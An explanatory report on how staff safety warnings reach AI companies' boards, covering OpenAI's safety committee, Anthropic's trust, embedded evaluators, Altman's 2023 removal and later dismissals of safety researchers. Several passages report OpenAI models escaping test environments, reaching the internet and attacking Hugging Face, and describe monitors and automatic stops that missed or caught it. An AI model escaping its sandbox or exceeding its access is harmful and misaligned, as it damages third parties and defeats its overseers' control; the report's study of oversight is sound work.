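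The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing models for the US government. He also joined the SSC, and he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet the requirement, although the announcement doesn't say so.

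Christiano has technical knowledge and thinks the danger is high. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A worried researcher would probably find him receptive, but he is one member of a committee. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took these issues.

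The company's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time as the second director, but it had not appeared by early September. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when the SSC has delayed releases, what resources the committee has, and how the company informs the committee of safety incidents.

### Stopping a model before release

Power over releases comes too late if a model does harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The SSC's remit includes development, but all the known examples of its power concern releases. Whether it could order the company to stop a training run depends on the unpublished contract.

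OpenAI has since proposed giving this power to executives. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured set of safety documents, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), which lists the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under the proposal, a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

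Individual vetoes can make a large difference. Suppose each of three managers would object to 30% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one objects to a dangerous run is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

compared with about 22% if stopping the run took two votes out of three. The cost is more false alarms, since single vetoes would also stop 27% of safe runs, while a majority would stop only 3%. In practice the three managers share a chief executive and a schedule, so they are unlikely to judge independently. If they always agreed, three vetoes would be no better than one.

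In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

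An automatic stop avoids an argument with an executive, at least for dangers that a monitor can detect. The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders a stop, so they don't help a researcher whose managers see no reason to order one. She could try to persuade the head of safety to use a veto. If all the managers with a veto disagreed with her, she would need the SSC, whose authority over training is uncertain.

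### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it has no power over the company's models. As Anthropic described the design in 2023, five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of stock that gives them this power. The number of directors they could elect was to rise over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly change the company.

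Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who included Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither management nor investors can vote them out individually.

The LTBT's trustees could respond to a bad launch decision by pressing the directors to reverse it or by replacing the directors they had elected. Replacing directors would take too long to affect a launch days away, although the threat might work sooner. Anthropic says it expects the trustees to leave day-to-day decisions alone and deal with longer-term questions, such as whether leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a pattern of ignored warnings than to hearing an appeal about a single warning.

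Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's directors may consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. An Anthropic executive can therefore openly defend a launch by arguing that a delay would reduce revenue. The trust must use its powers to ensure that the directors balance stockholders' interests responsibly against the public benefit.

Stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required majority rises as the trust gains power over the board. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and says it needs a way to correct design mistakes, which is reasonable for such an unusual body. But this means that stockholders, who would lose money if the trust backed an expensive safety decision, can vote on the trust's powers. The trustees' protection depends on the threshold and on who owns the shares. If the threshold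 were 80%, for example, stockholders with more than 20% of the votes could block a change.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Can halt a single release | Yes | No, only through the directors |
| Can remove company directors | No, but the Foundation's board can | Yes, those it elects |
| Weighs stockholders' financial interests | No | Yes, against the public benefit |
| Known use of its power over management | Two formal requests for delay | Election of directors |

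The trustees also depend on others for information. They received management's own reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the published reporting policy, a researcher's objection goes to an executive first, so the trustees might never see it unless a director passed it on or the researcher wrote to them directly.

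### Companies that founders control

In an ordinary corporation, as Anthropic explains, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chief executive and chairman, and his shares carry extra votes that give him a majority. Meta's independent directors can argue with him and vote against him, but he can replace them, so if he had approved the launch himself, the researcher would be appealing to people who depend on him for their seats. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI.

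The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in a slightly better position to act. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the shareholder votes, but neither is chief executive. Directors could overrule the chief executive on a safety question if the founders agreed or stayed out of it. Google DeepMind's leaders can recommend holding back a model, but Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and can overrule them.

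Founder control can help safety because a founder who can't be outvoted can give up a year of revenue for it without losing his job, whereas a chief executive with impatient investors may not dare to. If the researcher convinced the founder, he could stop the launch the same day. But if she failed, no director could overrule him for long, even if he was wrong.

### An internal auditor for the board

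Even directors with a firm legal power to halt a release need information from someone other than the executives who want to proceed. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Banks and most other listed companies already divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". The first is the teams that make and sell the product. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which tells the board how far it can trust what the other two report.

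At an AI company, auditors would look at how staff choose which dangers to test for, and challenge people who want to release the model when they interpret the results favourably. They would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was really following its safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Schuett also suggests that they serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

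This would suit the researcher's case well. An auditor would only have to establish whether the company had planned certain tests, ended them early and told the directors, not whether the model was dangerous. The auditor could do that in a day or two using documents and interviews.

Schuett discusses three limitations. Auditors create friction and may delay releases, which he considers acceptable because rushed releases can also hurt the company. Management can find informal ways to influence the auditors. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

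Cases in finance support the worry about influence over internal auditors. Internal auditors exposed the fraud at WorldCom, but at Lehman Brothers and Danske Bank their reports made whistleblowers' allegations seem resolved. The board should appoint the auditor and set the auditor's pay, and the auditor should not investigate complaints about the audit team.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders are harder for management to influence, but they usually see much less than insiders do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. Nuclear regulators and banking supervisors already station people on site.

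AI companies have hosted outside evaluators twice. In March 2026, a member of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that had left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that one in less than 24 hours. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has also promised ongoing access.

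METR's public report on the Anthropic pilot doesn't describe any procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues propose one with three levels:

1. Evaluators report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must answer for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as the SSC or the LTBT.
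3. In exceptional cases, if the oversight body also fails to act, the concern goes to a government agency.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that each level has a weakness. The senior employee may play down an awkward finding or lack the authority to act on it. An oversight body helps only if it is independent and can compel the company to act. While hosting evaluators is voluntary, the threat of a report to government might make companies refuse to host them, so Charnock and colleagues treat this level as a later step.

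They don't define what makes a concern serious enough for the board, and a company could use that gap to keep disputes at the first level. An AI company could close the gap as the regulator did at Millstone, by giving the SSC or the LTBT every report on the day the responsible executive gets it. Directors would have more to read, but quarterly reports would be a small burden.

Evaluators might also hear about disputes that staff haven't taken to anyone senior. Charnock and colleagues mention that employees may reveal such concerns in interviews, though they list this among the drawbacks for developers. They warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Evaluators who stay for months are more likely to earn trust than a team that visits for six days, but they may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the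 evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings from time to time.

The proposal would not yet cover the researcher's case. Its minimum scope is how a company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities appear only in an appendix of possible extensions, so an evaluator working in the company's offices could learn that the cyberattack tests had ended early and still have no agreed right to tell the board.

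## What did the removal of Sam Altman in 2023 show?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, after two of his most senior colleagues had given directors evidence against him. Four days later it agreed to rehire him. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of an AI company's board acting against its chief executive on information from staff. Many of the people involved have since testified about it in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission.

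At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, his deputy Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

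### How the complaint reached the directors

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He then took his concerns to Toner, and later discussed them with D'Angelo and McCauley. The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) describes weeks of furtive discussions.

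The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them in a self-deleting email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Sutskever was also a director, so he could go to the others directly rather than through a compliance office. OpenAI did not create an anonymous hotline for staff until March 2024.

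Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already tried to settle the matter with Altman. According to Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, she wrote a list of complaints in September 2022 about constant changes of priority and about hearing Altman's concerns from other people, and she apparently gave him the list. The memo had a section on "subtle retaliation" for her feedback.

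Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. He repeated claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, but contacted no one who could confirm them. He also didn't speak to a colleague who, according to the memo, had attended Murati's meetings with Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He had suggested people for the other directors to interview, but didn't know whether they did. He now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

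### What the directors didn't know

The directors also had reasons of their own to distrust Altman. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling them. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the whole board raised concerns about this, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider. Reports of Toner's testimony differ on how she found out about the launch. In Slashdot's account, an employee asked another director whether the board knew, while Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she saw screenshots on Twitter. Both may be true. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

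Other incidents concerned safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft also released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that this version posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful models, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

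Murati gave the most direct evidence. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever's memo covered what seems to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But under questioning, he said he didn't know whether that model had gone through the review, and admitted he hadn't really known whether Altman had opposed a review.

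McCauley described a dispute among the directors. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley said Altman then lied to another director, claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever had at one point supported Toner's removal because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

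These incidents made the directors doubt whether they could oversee the company. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. The directors had learned of several incidents more or less by chance, from an employee's question, social media or a colleague's screenshots, so they could reasonably suspect there were others they hadn't heard about.

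### Four days in November

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the next day that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

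The directors had not warned Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the board "never gave me a specific answer" about why it had dismissed Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Yet Murati texted Altman that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The directors evidently had a case they were willing to explain in private, but they didn't explain it to the investor and staff whose reaction decided the outcome.

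Murati didn't explain it either. According to Toner, she told the directors she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision, and had no interest in telling her team that her complaints had been a significant factor in it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On the Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

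By Sutskever's account, the board also spent part of that weekend discussing a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and recalled Toner as the most supportive of it, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with the mission. A charity's director can defend that view, since a charity exists to serve its purpose and not to preserve itself, but it gave the executives little reason to help the board.

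Microsoft then hired Altman to lead a new AI lab and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. It also offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him, according to Fortune (2024). More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

Altman testified that he agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed. Jurors in Musk's case saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

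### The review and Altman's account

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report. WilmerHale concluded that trust had broken down, that the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

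That last finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't oblige it to. The summary also leaves open whether Altman misled the directors. Another reason for caution is that the committee members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

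Altman rejects the accusation of dishonesty. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he said his dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about the charity's mission and money, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman was candid.

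Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Their accounts partly overlap, because Sutskever took much of his evidence from Murati, and Toner and McCauley had heard from both. But each director also had first-hand experience, such as not hearing about ChatGPT. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, which might bias them against Altman. But Sutskever also has a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI. He testified that his stake in it was worth about $7 billion, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. The testimony makes it likely that Altman left directors badly informed, but it is weaker evidence that he did so deliberately every time.

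### Was safety the reason?

WilmerHale found that the decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, testified that her own issue with Altman was not safety but "Sam creating chaos". Toner said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). She gave the board's reasons as Altman's lack of honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and the two executives' concerns about his management.

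Nobody in the published testimony describes an expert telling the directors that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The hypothetical researcher with the unfinished cyberattack tests would bring the board a different kind of complaint from those the directors heard in 2023. They didn't have to decide whether GPT-4 was safe, so the evidence can't show how they would have handled such a question.

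Safety helps explain why candour mattered so much to the board. Several of the disputed statements were about whether a model had passed a safety review, and a board that can't trust such statements can't oversee safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". So WilmerHale may well be right that no dangerous product prompted the decision, but at least some directors may also have been acting partly to protect their ability to stop one later.

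### How far the complaint got

This complaint went further internally than those at Lehman Brothers or Danske Bank. It reached directors with full legal power over the chief executive, unfiltered and in the complainant's own words, and they took it seriously enough to dismiss him.

OpenAI's directors didn't properly test the case against Altman. They hired no investigator first and never heard his side, whereas the directors of Barclays had hired an outside law firm before they punished their chief executive. Altman's supporters could then fairly call the process unjust, whatever he had done. The decision also didn't last. Sutskever lost his board seat, and he left the company in May 2024, though he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

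Campbell testified that she worried OpenAI's new board members lacked the safety experience of the directors they replaced. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced the hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees.

### Why the directors lost

Weak evidence is one possible explanation. It can't have swayed the staff directly, because they hadn't seen the memo, but it may have limited what the directors could safely say. If the directors had checked the main claims with several witnesses, they could have explained their decision on the first day. Instead, they had mostly second-hand screenshots and a main source who wouldn't support them in public.

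Money gave the staff a reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares, when the board dismissed him. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million worth, and thought that the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if he returned and a 20% chance if he didn't. His absence would then cost her $1.4 million on average:

(0.9 − 0.2) × $2 million = $1.4 million.

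That is a strong incentive, but we can't tell from the letter how many people acted on it. Employees who were loyal to Altman, angry at the board or afraid for the company would all have signed the same letter. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares. He signed because he didn't want the company destroyed, and Murati supported Altman's return because she thought OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both had helped to build the case against Altman, so signing the letter didn't prove confidence in him. Each person who threatened to leave also made a collapse more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

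Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, because they could keep their colleagues and their pay. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs, and many might have stayed. Toner called Microsoft a critical, if indirect, player, according to California Insider. Nadella said he wanted to reassure customers and stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining a competitor. Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised the letter, according to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*. Even so, Microsoft's offer was enough to make the letter dangerous to the board.

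Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably explains why the board gave way so quickly, but the directors' poor preparation made the offer much more effective. They had a whole weekend to explain themselves before staff signed a letter threatening to resign. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever hadn't expected staff "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A better-prepared board would have made sure before the vote that its interim chief executive would defend the decision, and would have had an answer ready for Nadella.

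The four directors who dismissed Altman had a good reason not to warn him before the vote. He and Brockman would presumably have voted against the dismissal, so all four had to vote for it. If one had changed their mind, the vote would have tied three to three, and Sutskever did change his mind within days. But this risk was a poor reason for failing to give staff and Microsoft an explanation after the vote.

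The directors could also have tried something less drastic. They could have required the Deployment Safety Board to send them its decisions directly or insisted on advance notice of every launch, and hired a law firm to investigate their other concerns. The present Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release without dismissing anyone. These steps might not have restored the directors' trust in Altman, but they would have given the board better information about safety reviews, and it is very unlikely that 750 people would have threatened to resign over them.

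## What became of AI staff's safety warnings after 2023?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman because they doubted his candour. Since then, staff at AI companies have more often warned about a specific danger, such as weak security or a badly monitored test. The best-documented cases are all at OpenAI, partly because journalists cover it closely. In most of these cases, the person who gave the warning lost their job, and the company and the employee disagree about why.

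### A security memo to the directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he argued in a memo that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He described the memo in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that colleagues and some of the company's leaders found it helpful. He said he also sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident that happened a few weeks after he wrote it.

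Aschenbrenner says that executives were unhappy that he had taken a memo to the board, and that human resources formally warned him for it. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed him for leaking information. He had removed what he considered sensitive from a document about safety and security planning and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He says OpenAI told him that the memo to the board was the reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

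OpenAI denied this in July 2024, telling The New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Nobody outside the company can check the written warning, and it isn't publicly known what the directors did with the memo. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) didn't exist until the month after his dismissal.

His worry about security looks reasonable in hindsight, although the evidence is from 2026 and doesn't prove that security was poor in 2023. In September 2026, independent researchers said they had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They also said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough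 about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his concern reached directors, who had power over the executives, and he was punished for taking it to them. Colleagues who heard about his punishment would have learned not to write to a director, whatever the company's policy said.

### A safety executive and a product launch

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the vice president who led its product policy team, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. She had opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues she feared it would harm some users, and that the company's measures for blocking child exploitation material and keeping adult content away from teenagers weren't good enough.

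OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The published accounts don't mention any role for the board.

In March, OpenAI postponed the feature, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. She had wanted a delay, but there is no good evidence that she caused it.

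Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the company has a legitimate reason to protect whoever complained about her. A director with access to the file could learn much more in an afternoon, including whether the complaint came before or after she opposed the launch and whether the investigator worked for the executives she had opposed. Both facts would be informative, though neither would prove a motive.

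### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

Some months before the summer of 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would be ready on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the messages, so this exchange is better documented than most.

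In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organisations. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

The two employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI said in October that it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay favors the monitors, since the company already knew what they needed to catch, but 30 hours is plenty of time to stop a test.

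Better monitoring might not have been enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff on call may have misread the alert. But if they knew that executives had already put the schedule ahead of extra monitoring, they also had less reason to stop a test on a suspicion.

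Little is known about what the SSC had been told. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. It hasn't said whether the committee heard about the two employees' emails or about earlier occasions on which models had escaped their test environments. The executives who had rejected the warning had little reason to pass it on, and no published account describes the employees taking it beyond them, so it may never have been escalated internally.

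OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). But on 31 August, when it answered members of Congress who had asked about the attack, it didn't mention the emails. Those members learned about the emails from the newspaper a month later.

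Rejecting the warning didn't keep OpenAI on schedule for long either. After the attack, it paused some work on its models and delayed its next one, Astra. Setting up the extra monitoring would probably have delayed OpenAI less, though we don't know how long it would have taken.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour in it. Both had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during the investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. A Wall Street Journal article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), described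 the three as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

It isn't clear that executives had rejected their concerns. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on commitments to keep their models monitorable. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. The dispute that ended in his dismissal was apparently about whom he could talk to and what he could show them.

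Each of the three gives a different account:

- Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him, verbally and not in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replies that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
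- Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. He says he checked his work with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News, it also denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out".

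OpenAI has published no details, but the press has reported some. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was working at the time for Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate the attack. Nolan notes that, according to Bloomberg, at least some of the information at issue was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

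On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They deny being the source of a press article about a new, less monitorable kind of model, and say the article damaged their own work. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They write that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

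If that is true, the investigation had a serious gap. KPMG's investigators at HBOS at least spent 80 hours on interviews. Under its policy, OpenAI promises to interview those involved when someone reports misconduct, and the same care seems appropriate when the company suspects its own safety staff.

In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to host outside evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and circulate the letter internally. They don't ask for their jobs back. They warn that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

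OpenAI replied with a public statement and a memo to staff. No published account describes the SSC examining the dismissals, although the letter alleges conduct that could stop warnings from reaching the committee.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November, though such a letter can't compel a reply. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar had already judged the companies' answers to an August request inadequate.

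Government bodies with stronger powers have also opened inquiries. Besides California's subpoena, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, these inquiries all concern the companies' security and safety practices, not the dismissals.

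### When the stated reason is confidentiality

Aschenbrenner and Balesni give similar accounts, two and a half years apart. Each shared material with outside researchers, says he removed the sensitive parts first, and thought this was normal at OpenAI. In both cases, OpenAI said its reason was the handling of information.

A company can have good reasons for such a dismissal. Details of its infrastructure would help an attacker, and disappearing messages prevent it from finding out later what an employee revealed. Aschenbrenner himself complained in his memo that OpenAI protected its secrets badly, and a company that took his advice would control information more strictly. Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

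But a real breach of the rules isn't necessarily the reason for a dismissal. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people at a company who work with outside safety groups have at some time broken the letter of its confidentiality policy, and that ten of those 40 have also annoyed executives by raising concerns. If the company investigates and dismisses all ten, but only three of the other 30, every dismissal will rest on a real breach, yet the critics will be ten times as likely as the others who broke the policy to lose their jobs.

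To tell the difference, an investigator would have to see how the company treated people who did the same thing but hadn't criticised the company. The lawmakers' question about other dismissals covers only half of this comparison, because it concerns other critics. A comparison with staff who shared similar documents and kept their jobs would reveal more.

Vague rules make selective enforcement easier. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Someone who briefs outside evaluators under those conditions can hardly avoid judgement calls. If the company had specified whom he could talk to and which documents he could show them, he would have been safer, and OpenAI would have had a much clearer case against him if he had gone further.

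Wang's case doesn't fit this pattern, because by her account it involved no outsiders. If she did report the mistake within minutes, dismissal looks harsh, but OpenAI has alleged a number of violations and she has described only one. It's quite possible that the company was justified in one of the three cases and not in the others.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Fewer disputes have become public at the other large American developers, and most of the known ones are about how people use a product rather than whether a model is too dangerous to build.

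In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations and set up a body to prevent military use of its technology. Signatories told TIME that August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

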